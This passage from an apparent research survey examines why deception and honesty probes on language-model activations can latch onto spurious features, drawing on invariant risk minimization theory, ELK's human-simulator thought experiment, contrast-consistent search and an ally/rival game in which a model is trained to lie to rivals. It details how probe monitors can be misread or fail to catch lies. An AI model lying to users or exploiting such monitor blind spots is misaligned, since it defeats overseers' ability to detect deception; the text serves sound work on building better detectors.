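Creager and colleagues had acknowledged that their method, EIIL, works only if the spurious feature is known in advance or a reference model relies on it. In one test, they varied the share of flipped labels in Colored MNIST. When more than 20 percent were flipped, colour predicted the label better than shape, and EIIL matched or beat IRM. EIIL failed when fewer than 10 percent were flipped, because shape was then the better predictor and the reference model learned it instead. For photographs, it is often reasonable to assume that the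 reference model relies on the spurious feature. On Waterbirds, EIIL raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3 to 78.7 percent without any labels for the background, compared with 84.6 percent for a method that had them.

A better way of guessing environments would not remove the problem. Lin and colleagues note that a method that can sort examples by label could put every deceptive transcript in one environment and every honest one in the other. The label is then constant within each environment whatever the features are, so falsity looks just as unstable as the request. They also show that the right kind of extra information about each example, such as when it was recorded, can replace environment labels.

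Another solution is to assume something about the features. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) proves the same impossibility for graphs, which are structures of linked nodes, such as molecules. In its example, the invariant feature disagrees with the label 20 percent of the time in both environments, while the spurious one disagrees 10 percent of the time in one environment and 30 percent in the other. When the environments are pooled, both features disagree with the label 20 percent of the time, so the labels cannot distinguish them. The paper excludes this case by assuming that the same feature has the stronger correlation with the label in every environment.

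Chen and colleagues say that this assumption also resolves the counterexample in *ZIN*, but given the numbers above, it does not seem to. In both sources of both histories, the request agrees with the label more often than falsity does, so both histories satisfy the assumption. Choosing between them requires knowing whether the stronger feature is the intended one. Their method also relies on an assistant model that must be sensitive to changes of environment, and somebody has to choose that model.

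### Perfect aliasing in a game of allies and rivals

Probe training sets can be worse than this example, because the candidate features may have the same value in every training example. Jayabahu studied this case, called perfect aliasing, with a simple game. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit, and the model is supposed to give an ally the correct bit and a rival the wrong one.

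Suppose a researcher trains a probe for the true bit on ally trials only. The true bit and the answer the game prescribes are the same on every one of these trials, so a probe trained to predict the prescribed answer would receive identical labels and end up with identical weights. On rival trials, the two labels are always opposites.

On rival trials the true bit and the prescribed answer are opposite, so the probe's AUROCs for the two labels sum to one. Swapping the labels reverses every comparison between a positive and a negative trial, which turns an AUROC of *a* for the true bit into 1 − *a* for the prescribed answer. This holds for any model and any layer because it depends only on the labels. A truth probe that scores far below chance on these trials is therefore a good probe for the prescribed answer.

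Jayabahu then used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 2 9B to play the game. Every prompt assigned new letters to the two values of the bit so that a probe could not rely on the answer's wording. In the evaluation, the trained model always lied to rivals. At the final layer, the probe trained on ally trials averaged an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials across three training runs. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. Someone who saw only the 0.006 might have concluded that training had taught the model to hide the truth or stop representing it.

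Perfect aliasing between two labels doesn't determine which one a probe will follow. The probe trained only on ally trials could reach 1.000 on rival trials at earlier layers and became inverted only at later ones. Two other models had learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, and for them the ally-only probe scored 0.815 and 0.969 at the final layer.

One of the comparison's two main weaknesses is that the prompt states the bit, so the successful probe may be reading a copy of the input rather than something the model worked out. Jayabahu addressed this with a version in which the model must infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive, the mixed probe stayed at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. This is evidence against simple copying. But the models in this version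 lied to rivals only part of the time, and three attempts to train a reliable liar failed.

The other weakness is that the mixed probe had 700 training examples and the ally-only probe had about 350. More ally trials would only add examples on which the labels agree, so they probably could not resolve the ambiguity, but they might have changed which label the probe happened to follow. The remedy also requires labelled examples of the model deceiving, which are unavailable for a model that nobody has caught yet.

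The mixed probe's direction was better for detection and worse for steering. In a model instructed to deceive, adding varying amounts of the ally-only direction at one layer moved the share of truthful answers between 0.161 and 0.929 on rival trials where the bit was 1. The mixed direction moved it only between 0.365 and 0.524.

### Refitting a probe for each condition

The same ambiguity can create differences between conditions that have little to do with the model. Researchers who compare prompts or training checkpoints often train a new probe for each one. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B system prompts that told it, in different words, how to treat rivals, and compared two ways of measuring the result on 14 of them. Jayabahu retrained a "refitted" probe on the ally trials of each prompt, but trained a "frozen" probe only once, on a reference prompt, and then applied it unchanged.

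On rival trials, the frozen probe had AUROCs from 0.875 to 1.000. The refitted probes ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, which on its own would suggest that some prompts reverse the model's representation of the truth. The largest gap was under one prompt, where the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same trials. Both had classified held-out ally trials perfectly, so the usual validation gave no reason to prefer either. The model's behaviour did not explain the spread in the refitted scores either. Under two prompts with almost the same rate of lying, 80.3 and 80.5 percent, the refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

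Freezing a probe is not always better than refitting it. In Jayabahu's test, frozen probes that had learned the stated bit from both kinds of trial fell to an AUROC as low as 0.282 on the version with queues, while refitted probes reached 1.000. Reporting both numbers at least shows whether a difference could come from the probe.

### How far the instruction pairs are aliased

Jayabahu also calculates how closely two labels agree when researchers train probes on contrasting instructions. Suppose that a model lies at rate d_h under the honest instruction and d_d under the deceptive one, with equally many examples of each and a task where the deceptive instruction really calls for a lie. The label "the instruction was deceptive" then agrees with "the model lied" at the rate

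γ = ½[(1 − d_h) + d_d].

If a model always obeys the instruction to be honest or deceptive, the instruction label always matches the label for what the model did, so γ = 1 and the two labels are perfectly aliased. Llama 3.1 8B lied in 11.8 percent of cases under the honest instruction and 68.8 percent under the deceptive one, so γ was about 0.785. Only examples where the two labels disagree can show which one a probe follows, and an experimenter can count these without training a probe.

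In the training set that Natarajan and colleagues used, each supplied statement appears under both instructions. If a share f of the statements is false, then "the statement is false" matches the training label at a rate of ½[(1 − f) + f], which is one half for every f. The label therefore carries no information about falsity. Of the two features in the transcript example, this training set clearly favours the request. But the request is still perfectly correlated with the instruction's wording and the role it sets up.

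### The direct translator and the human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, presents a thought experiment with the same structure. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A prediction model forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system picks a sequence whose forecast looks good to humans. Some sequences look good only because they tamper with the camera. The prediction model must in some sense represent the tampering, or it could not forecast the picture so accurately.

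The obvious remedy is to train a second component, the reporter, which uses the prediction model's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Humans can supply answers only for situations that they understand. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would fit those answers equally well:

- The direct translator converts what the prediction model represents about the vault into human terms.
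- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as the answer.

As long as the people who wrote the training answers were right, the two reporters give the same answers in training and so have the same loss. They differ when a plan would fool a human observer, which is when the answer matters most. In the terms of the previous examples, "the diamond is there" and "a human would believe that the diamond is there" are perfectly aliased in training.

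Labelling errors put the direct translator at a further disadvantage in training, because the human simulator reproduces people's mistakes and the translator doesn't. Similarly, label errors in Colored MNIST made colour a better predictor of the label than shape. In both cases, the classifier that fits the labels better is further from what the experimenter wanted.

One could try to break the tie with an extra preference. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more when the prediction model's internal state changes, on the theory that a human simulator would ignore most of that state. The counterexample is a human simulator that uses the state as a source of random numbers to pick among the situations a human would consider consistent with the video. Its answers vary a lot but are no more honest. This does not show that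 every such preference fails, but a preference has to favour the translator specifically, and rewarding variability does not do that.

### A consistency test that any feature can pass

If labels can be this misleading, one might try to do without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed to identify truth by its logical properties. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a yes-or-no question and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with "No" (x⁻). After removing the average difference between the two versions, it trains a linear probe that turns each activation into a probability p of being true. For each question it minimises the sum of two penalties:

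consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency penalty requires the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to one. The confidence penalty rules out the trivial solution of assigning every statement a probability of one half. Burns and colleagues argued that few other features in a language model would satisfy these conditions.

Over ten datasets, the method averaged 71.2 percent accuracy, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers after calibration and 83.7 percent for a probe trained with labels. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the probe's accuracy stayed high.

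However, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that the conditions hardly restrict the probe. Take any yes-or-no property h of the questions, such as whether the question mentions an animal, coded as 1 or 0. Define a probe by p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Then the consistency penalty is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0, and the confidence penalty is min{h, 1 − h}² = 0 because one of the two numbers is always zero. The probe therefore has the lowest possible total penalty, even though its output depends only on h.

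A second theorem covers probes that are not perfectly confident. For any property g, any probe can be turned into one that predicts g by replacing p with 1 − p on both versions of every question where the probe's prediction differs from g. The new probe has exactly the same loss as the original under a version of the confidence penalty that treats 0 and 1 alike.

The theorems show that such probes exist, but a linear probe may be unable to express some of them, and training may not find them. Farquhar and colleagues tested what the method finds in practice. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews, and trained probes on the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The probes' accuracy on whether a review was positive fell to 50 percent. Many learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly instead, and whether a probe did so depended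 only on the random numbers used to start its training.

In a more realistic variant, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the tone of the review. In another variant, Alice's dislike of capitalism led her to misclassify texts about companies. Almost half of the probes matched her labels on those texts and were accurate on the others. The effect varied between models, and one instruction-tuned model showed it only after the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues also note that the probes may only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one in the answer, without representing her opinion, which would give the same results.

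Burns suggested that truth-like features might be few enough to list and check one by one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because a model trained on internet text benefits from representing what many different people and groups believe. Each of those sets of beliefs can be consistent in the same way as the model's own, so adding more logical requirements may not single out the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues conjecture that future methods will have the same problem. The human simulator gives this some support, because a simulated person's beliefs could pass demanding consistency tests.

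### From images to activations

The theorem in *ZIN* applies unchanged to language models because it does not depend on any property of images. It assumes that the input contains both features and that the label is the only other information. Activations meet the first condition whenever a probe could read either feature from them. A larger model or a more flexible probe does not help, because the examples themselves are ambiguous.

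Researchers can change the second condition. They usually know more about their transcripts than the labels record, such as who wrote the prompt, which model replied and whether it chose its own words. They can also run the model again with one part of the prompt altered, which is much easier than altering one part of a physical scene. The theorem doesn't apply to a method that makes proper use of this knowledge.

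The theorem rules out any guarantee that a probe trained on ambiguous labels will be right, but some methods succeed without one. Ordinary training followed the intended feature on MCOLOR, Jayabahu's ally-only probes tracked the truth correctly at some layers, and contrast-consistent search often found the right answers with ordinary prompts. Each method had a built-in tendency that happened to suit the data. The Redwood contests suggest that probes tend to follow whichever feature changes the activations more, and lying was among the weakest features tested. An honesty probe trained on ambiguous labels may therefore be less likely than an image classifier to follow the intended feature.

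Checking whether such a probe found the intended feature by luck requires test cases where the candidate features disagree and where someone knows the right answer independently of the original labels. For example, von Klinski and colleagues placed true and false answers after the same persona prompt.

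## Learning what stays the same across environments

In the falsity history, a researcher who knows which source each transcript came from can identify falsity as the only feature that agrees with the label equally often in both sources. The combination of falsity and a request for a lie has a less stable relationship to the label. When both are present, the label is "deceptive" in 92 percent of cases in the first source and 96 percent in the second.

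Arjovsky and colleagues' invariant risk minimization (IRM) makes this kind of stability a training objective. It aims to learn features for which the same classifier works best in every environment.

### One stable coefficient

Arjovsky and colleagues explain the idea with three variables:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The task is to predict Y. X₁ is a cause of Y and X₂ is an effect of it. The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. The table shows the best linear predictor in each environment and its mean squared error.

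| Variables used | Predictor, σ² = 10 | Predictor, σ² = 20 | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ only | 1.000 X₁ | 1.000 X₁ | 10 and 20 |
| X₂ only | 0.952 X₂ | 0.976 X₂ | 0.95 and 0.98 |
| Both | 0.091 X₁ + 0.909 X₂ | 0.048 X₁ + 0.952 X₂ | 0.91 and 0.95 |

Only the predictor that uses X₁ alone has the same coefficient in both environments. But ordinary training relies almost entirely on X₂, because that cuts the error by a factor of ten or more. This works as long as X₂ remains a noisy copy of Y. If something later sets X₂ to a million regardless of Y, a predictor that uses X₂ will be wrong by more than 900,000, while the predictor based on X₁ is unaffected.

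Three other remedies fail on this example. Training for the lowest error in the worst environment amounts to ordinary training with some environments weighted more heavily, so X₂ keeps its large coefficient. Requiring the features to have the same distribution everywhere rules out X₁, because its variance doubles between the environments. Requiring the prediction errors to have the same distribution fails because the noise in Y also changes.

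### From a constraint to a penalty

IRM splits the predictor into a representation Φ, which extracts features from the input, and a classifier w, which makes a prediction from them. Write R_e for the average error in environment e. The full objective is to

minimise Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to the constraint that, for every e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower R_e than w.

The constraint removes unstable features, and the sum keeps the predictor useful. Without the sum, a representation that discards everything could satisfy the constraint.

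Solving this directly is hard, because any change to Φ means finding the best classifier again in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore derive a practical version, IRMv1, in two steps:

1. They replace the constraint with a penalty. The obvious penalty is the distance between w and the best classifier in each environment, but it behaves badly. If Φ shrinks X₂ towards zero, the best classifier compensates with an ever larger coefficient, so the distance explodes just before X₂ disappears. They use the gradient of the error instead. It is zero when w is the best classifier, and it changes smoothly.
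2. They fix w at the number 1. Doubling Φ and halving w leaves every prediction unchanged, so w can take any nonzero value without loss. Φ then outputs the prediction itself.

This gives the objective

Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (d/dw R_e(w · Φ) at w = 1)² ],

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative shows whether the error in an environment would fall if one multiplied all the predictions by a number slightly above or below 1.

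In the regression example, pooling the two environments and using only X₂ gives a coefficient of 0.968, which is slightly too large for the first environment and slightly too small for the second. If R_e is half the mean squared error, the derivatives of R_e in the two environments are +0.31 and −0.31. Ordinary training stops there because the derivatives cancel in the pooled data, but their squares are both positive and add up.

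One can also work out which predictors escape the penalty altogether. For a predictor aX₁ + bX₂, the derivative is zero when

σ²(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b² = 0.

With one environment, an ellipse of values for a and b solves this equation. With two environments that have different values of σ², both the bracket and b² must be zero, so b = 0 and a is either 0 or 1. Setting a = 0 predicts zero every time and has the larger error, so IRM selects a = 1, the stable predictor.

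However, the penalty weight λ has to be large. Summed over the two environments, half the squared error is 15 for X₁ alone and about 0.97 for the pooled predictor based on X₂. The pooled predictor's squared derivatives add up to only 0.195, so λ must exceed about 72 for X₁ to have a lower IRMv1 loss than this one alternative.

On Colored MNIST, IRMv1 reached 66.9 percent accuracy in the test environment, compared with 17.1 percent for ERM. Its training accuracy was 70.8 percent, lower than ERM's, as expected for a network that does not rely on colour.

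The comparison favoured IRMv1, though, because its settings were chosen partly by accuracy in the test environment, while ERM's were arbitrary. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues point this out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021). When they drew settings at random for both methods and trained with squared error, IRMv1 still clearly beat ERM. But the IRMv1 network that looked best on the training environments had a worse test loss than predicting zero for every image.

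### Mixtures that look stable

The regression example and Colored MNIST each have two environments and one spurious feature. With more spurious features, a mixture of them can look stable even though none of them is stable.

Suppose a probe can read two spurious cues, one from a transcript's format and one from the role that the prompt sets up. In dataset A, the format cue has an average strength of 3 in the direction of the label and the role cue has an average strength of 1. In dataset B, the strengths are swapped. Each cue has a variance of 1. Neither cue is stable by itself, but their sum has an average strength of 4 in both datasets, and the best classifier for the sum is the same in both, so the sum satisfies IRM's constraint exactly. A probe that uses only this sum is right 99.8 percent of the time. If the honesty feature has an average strength of 1 and the same variance, a probe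 that uses it alone is right 84 percent of the time, so IRM would pick the cues over honesty. In a new dataset where both cues point away from the label, at −3 and −1, the probe that uses their sum would be wrong 99.8 percent of the time.

A third dataset with strengths of 2 and 0 would expose the mixture, because the sum would then have a strength of 2 instead of 4. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove that the number of environments matters in this way in general. In their model, the target features have the same relationship to the label everywhere, while each environment has its own average for the d_e spurious dimensions. The data is a linear function of both, and there is an unlimited amount of it. With E environments, they show that:

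- If E > d_e, any predictor that satisfies IRM's constraint and is not trivial uses only the target features, apart from degenerate cases.
- If E ≤ d_e and the spurious averages are linearly independent, some predictor satisfies the constraint, uses spurious features, and has a lower error than the best predictor that avoids them.

Each environment after the first removes one spurious direction, so up to d_e + 1 − E can remain. A predictor that uses only spurious features has lower error than one that uses the target features in every environment where the stable mixture of those spurious features separates the labels more sharply than the target features do.

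An earlier theorem by Arjovsky and colleagues for the linear case requires about d − r + d/r environments, where d is the number of input dimensions and r is the number that Φ keeps. For a probe that reads a single direction from activations with 4,096 dimensions, the theorem requires about 8,200 environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues' bound is much lower because it counts only the spurious dimensions, but they also show that fewer environments would not be enough in their model.

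"The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization" proves a different kind of failure for nonlinear data. The paper constructs a predictor that uses only the target features near the training environments and matches the predictor that ordinary training produces everywhere else. Almost all the training data lies near those environments, so the IRMv1 penalty is exponentially small in d_e, the dimension of the spurious features. In an environment far enough from the training ones, the constructed predictor behaves like the ordinary one on nearly every example. If the spurious correlations are reversed strongly enough there, it is wrong more than 97 percent of the time.

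For probes, this theorem is less worrying than the linear one. It shows that a contrived bad solution exists, but not that training would find it. Kamath and colleagues note that it also depends on environments that barely overlap. A linear probe cannot switch rules between regions, though the more flexible probes that some deception researchers now use could in principle.

### What the simplified penalty overlooks

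IRMv1 can fail even with one spurious feature and many environments. Kamath and colleagues reduce Colored MNIST to two bits, shape and colour, with labels of +1 and −1. In their main counterexample, shape disagrees with the label 10 percent of the time in both training environments, and colour disagrees 20 percent in one and 25 percent in the other. The table shows the score for an image whose shape points to +1, and the loss in a test environment where colour disagrees with the label 90 percent of the time.

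| Method | Score if colour also points to +1 | Score if colour points to −1 | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1's condition, enforced exactly | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

IRMv1, the simplified version, depends on colour even more than ERM does. The full constraint requires each score to equal the average label among the images that receive it, in every environment. IRMv1 only checks whether multiplying all the scores by a common factor would help. In the first environment, the average label is 0.95 when both features point to +1 and 0.38 when only shape does. IRMv1 gives these cases scores of 0.96, which is too high, and 0.29, which is too low. The effects of these two errors cancel, so rescaling all the scores together would not help. The errors in the second environment cancel too.

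Adding more environments may not fix this. The simplified version of IRM picks the same predictor no matter how many environments are added, as long as colour disagrees with the label less than 28 percent of the time in each added environment. Full IRM needs only two environments here.

All three methods assign the label by shape, so they have the same accuracy and differ only in confidence, but that difference would still matter for a monitor. Suppose shape stands for falsity and colour for a request to lie. A monitor that flags scores above 0.5 would then catch both requested and unrequested lies with full IRM, but only requested ones with ERM or the simplified penalty.

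On a version of Colored MNIST with these proportions, neural networks trained with IRMv1 performed about as well as those trained with ERM. IRMv1 lost the advantage it had on the original dataset, but the networks did not show the disadvantage that the calculation predicts for exact solutions.

Kamath and colleagues describe two further problems:

- Several predictors can be stable, and the best one in training may not be the best elsewhere. In one of their examples, both variables have a stable relationship to the label, but the loss from using the second one depends on the environment. IRM prefers it whenever the training environments happen to suit it.
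- Real datasets are finite, so even a truly stable feature will show slightly different correlations in different samples. When Kamath and colleagues shifted the proportions in three environments by half a percentage point or less, the exact constraint left only the predictor that outputs zero. The penalty therefore has to be strong enough to remove the spurious features but weak enough to tolerate sampling noise.

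They knew of no principled way to choose λ.

### Results against tuned ordinary training

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) has shown little advantage in fair comparisons. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared IRM and similar methods on DomainBed, a collection of datasets. According to Kamath and colleagues' summary, empirical risk minimisation (ERM) with current networks and data augmentation performed as well as the best alternatives.

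More recent results are more favourable, but it's unclear how much the environments contributed to them. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ERM, IRM and Group DRO, which trains for the lowest error on the worst group. They used CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the spurious feature is whether the person is male. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent for the settings they call low and high diversity.

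| Dataset | Diversity | ERM | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Low | 54 | 61 | – |
| Colored MNIST | High | 76 | 84 | – |
| CelebA | Low | 76 | 82 | 85 |
| CelebA | High | 89 | 90 | 91 |
| Waterbirds | Low | 68 | 74 | 79 |
| Waterbirds | High | 84 | 86 | 87 |

IRM beats ERM in every row, and Group DRO beats both where it was tested. But in the low-diversity version of Colored MNIST, colour has the same relationship to the label in every training environment, so the environment labels carry no useful information. IRM's seven-point lead there must have another cause, perhaps that its penalty regularizes the network in general.

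For CelebA and Waterbirds, the high-diversity setting removes the spurious bias that the environments shared, rather than making it vary. This may explain why ERM improves by 13 points on CelebA and 16 on Waterbirds. IRM's lead over ERM shrinks from six points to one on CelebA and from six to two on Waterbirds. The results are compatible with diverse environments being useful, but they are weak evidence that IRM is the right way to use them.

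### Diversity and number

The theory in the same paper supports diversity more strongly. Zhou and colleagues assume Gaussian data with k target dimensions and d − k spurious ones, for d in total. In the simplest version of their model, the spurious features in environment e are the label times a vector μ_e specific to that environment, plus noise. They measure diversity by a separation parameter γ, which reflects how much the environments differ in their most variable spurious coordinate.

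If μ_e is the same in all environments, the separation is zero and no amount of data can identify the target features. For example, a hundred datasets in which role-play accompanies lying to the same degree would be no better than one for separating lying from role-play.

If the vectors do differ, and differ in every spurious direction, the number of examples needed in each environment is proportional to

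k(d − k) / (Eγ²).

Doubling the number of environments halves the number of examples needed in each, so the total stays the same. Doubling the separation between environments cuts the total to a quarter, so diversity matters more than number in reducing the total.

But the number of environments still matters, because the environments must differ in every spurious direction. The differences between E vectors span at most E − 1 directions, so covering all d − k spurious directions takes at least d − k + 1 environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues found the same threshold. However much they differ, a few environments can by themselves reveal only a few independent spurious features.

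Zhou and colleagues tested their method on artificial data with 20 coordinates, 4 of which were target features, and only 4 environments. At a separation of 0.1, the method found 20 percent of the target coordinates, the same as guessing would. At 0.6, it found all of them. The general condition would require 17 environments, but this task was easier because each feature had its own coordinate, so the method only had to decide which coordinates to keep rather than consider every possible mixture of them.

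They also suggest a simple diagnostic, which is to measure each coordinate's correlation with the label in every environment and take the difference between the highest and the lowest. If the median difference across coordinates is small, new kinds of environment are likely to be more useful than more data from the old ones. This could be computed from activations in minutes, before training any probe. But a large median would not guarantee that every spurious direction's correlation with the label varies across environments.

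### Hard to find in principle

Even when the data identifies the target feature, finding it may take too much computation. Zhou and colleagues prove a result of this kind under an unproven assumption. They consider the problem of finding a hidden direction with few nonzero coordinates from examples whose labels depend on it. They assume that no algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the input size can solve this problem in certain average cases.

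The proof uses the assumption to construct datasets with as few as two environments and a single target direction. Exhaustive search would find that direction from a moderate number of examples, but any polynomial-time algorithm that closely approximated the direction would contradict the assumption.

Zhou and colleagues motivate their assumption with the planted clique problem. In a graph of m points, each pair is joined with probability one half. Every pair within a hidden set of somewhat fewer than √m points is then joined too. Researchers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm can recover the hidden set, but Zhou and colleagues do not claim that their assumption follows from this belief.

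Algorithms published in October 2026 overturned a related belief, the exponential time hypothesis. It held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain type of logical formula can be true, grows exponentially with the number n of variables. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis, as does an algorithm from OpenAI. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the main term in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as 2^O(n log log n/√log n), which still grows far faster than any polynomial. According to Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that a computer could store.

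These algorithms do not contradict the assumption about planted cliques. The exponential time hypothesis supported lower bounds for finding cliques in arbitrary graphs, which have now lost that support. But the planted version concerns random graphs, and nobody thought it needed exponential time. Checking all sets of a few times log m points already solves it in roughly m^(log m) steps, which is more than polynomial but far fewer than the new 3-SAT algorithms take. A proof that P equals NP would refute the assumption, but Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) concluded that none of the 722 other mathematical manuscripts OpenAI released earlier that month brought that question closer to an answer. The hardness result therefore still depends on the assumption, as it did before October.

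The difficulty may also have little to do with spurious features. In the construction, the spurious part is a single extra coordinate that is easy to detect because its correlation with the label changes between environments. The hard part is finding any predictive direction among the remaining coordinates, and this would still be hard without the spurious feature. Honesty probes seem to have the opposite problem, since ordinary training finds predictive directions in activations very easily. Zhou and colleagues also list easier cases, such as when spurious features can be identified by their changing correlations.

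### Environments for an honesty probe

Photographs come with natural environments, such as the country or the camera. For honesty, someone has to decide what should count as one. The possibilities include the following:

| Environment | What varies | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Topic, length, layout and author | "Deceptive" may mean different things in different datasets |
| Persona | How closely role-play accompanies false statements | The persona may determine the label |
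| Incentive | The reason to lie | The share of lies may change as well |
| Format | Layout and wording | Other spurious features may stay the same |

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) needs environments that vary the spurious features without changing the relationship between the target feature and the label. Using different datasets as environments varies the spurious features most, but it may also change that relationship. For example, one dataset may count a role-played falsehood as a lie while another counts only attempts to mislead the user. No single honesty classifier would then be best for both datasets.

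Personas work only if each one comes with both labels, as in the persona test by von Klinski and colleagues.

Incentives can also cause a problem by changing how often a model lies. Suppose a probe uses the honesty feature to classify 90 percent of lies and 90 percent of honest replies correctly. In a setting where half of the replies are lies, 90 percent of the replies it flags as lies are lies. In a setting where a tenth are lies, only half of the flagged replies are. The best classifier on top of the clean feature differs between the two settings, so IRM would penalise that feature. Keeping the share of lies equal in every setting avoids this.

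Suppose a researcher has a dozen suitable settings. By Rosenfeld and colleagues' count, these can rule out at most 11 independent spurious directions. Boxo and colleagues found about 20 directions that predicted deception in a small model and nearly 100 in some larger ones. If one of these was honesty and the rest were spurious and varied independently, up to 8 spurious directions could remain in the small model and 88 in a model with 100. These figures are illustrations rather than estimates, because a single cue, such as a persona, might account for many of the directions, and others may also reflect honesty.

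A dozen settings could be enough under stronger assumptions:

- The spurious features vary in only a few directions. If there are five, six sufficiently different settings are enough in the linear model.
- Each feature has its own known coordinate, as in the experiment with 4 environments and 16 spurious coordinates. Raw activations generally don't have this property.
- The inputs take finitely many values, and the environments depend on some underlying quantity in a very regular (analytic) way. Kamath and colleagues prove that almost any two environments then determine which features are stable under full IRM. Their corresponding result for the simplified constraint needs infinitely many environments.

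It is easy to add IRMv1 to a linear probe. With a score s, a label y of +1 or −1 and the usual logistic loss, the penalty for each setting is the square of the average of

ys / (1 + e^(ys)).

But the term in this formula is almost zero when the probe classifies an example correctly with a high score. At ys = 10, for instance, it is below 0.0005. A probe on activations can often classify every training example correctly, whichever feature it uses. Scaling up its scores then brings both the error and the penalty close to zero in every setting, so IRMv1 no longer distinguishes honesty from role-play. To keep the penalty effective, one would have to restrict the probe, for example by first reducing the activations to a few dozen dimensions, or collect many more examples than there are dimensions.

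The experiments by Arjovsky, Kamath and Zhou and their colleagues all use images or artificial data, so they cannot show how well an honesty probe trained this way would perform. A fair test would hold out entire settings, choose λ without looking at them, and compare the probe with an ordinary one that was trained on the same remaining settings and tuned equally. The ordinary probe might do well, since Arjovsky and colleagues expect ERM to work when the data comes from a great many environments and some predictor makes no errors in any of them.

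The choice of settings is likely to matter more than the choice of penalty. If every lie in all twelve settings follows an instruction to lie, the instruction is related to the label in the same way in each setting, so neither method can remove its influence. Adding one setting in which the model lies without being instructed to, or tells the truth despite the instruction, could help more than adding ten that only vary the topic.

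## Honesty probes trained on one setting or many

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel et al., 2026) reports that a single linear probe trained on many kinds of lie did well on every kind the researchers had collected. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar et al., 2026) reports that training a detector on more kinds of lie hardly helped it with kinds it had not seen. These findings can both be right, because a direction that fits every setting in the training data may not fit a new one.

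### A probe fitted to every domain

Ying and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B. They collected true and false statements of five types: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional (such as that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor) and ethical. They also built two datasets in which the user's wishes matter:

- **Sycophantic lying.** The model first answers a science question on its own. Then a user with an impressive biography prefers a different answer, and the model switches to it. In the honest counterpart, the user prefers the answer that the model had already given.
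- **Expectation-inverted lying.** The prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement now breaks the user's expectation, so Ying and colleagues label the true statement as the lie.

To these they added the insider-trading, sandbagging and role-play scenarios from earlier work on deception probes.

Every probe scored above 0.95 AUROC on new examples from its own domain. Probes trained on one of the five types of statement also worked on the other four, but they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the plain statements, so it tended to rank them backwards, as expected from its labels. A probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each domain as the best single-domain probe.

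Ying and colleagues conclude that poor transfer does not rule out a general truth direction, since training on one domain may fail to find it. This reasoning is sound, but they tested the probe trained on all domains on new examples from those domains, which doesn't show how it would do on another kind of lie.

It is also unclear what this probe measures. Von Klinski and colleagues count a true answer after a flat-earther prompt as honest, and Natarajan and colleagues treat the alarm on the truthful Boeing spokesperson as an error. But under the expectation-inverted labels, a true statement from a model told to be dishonest is a lie. No probe can match both conventions on the same transcript. Breaking the user's expectation doesn't describe every lie in the training set either, because a sycophantic lie gives the user the answer they wanted.

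### Comparing directions by the scores they give

Ying and colleagues then asked whether the angle between two probes predicts transfer. The ordinary cosine gives every coordinate equal weight, although their activations varied along fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. A probe's weights in the other dimensions hardly affect its scores but can dominate the cosine. They therefore used the Mahalanobis cosine,

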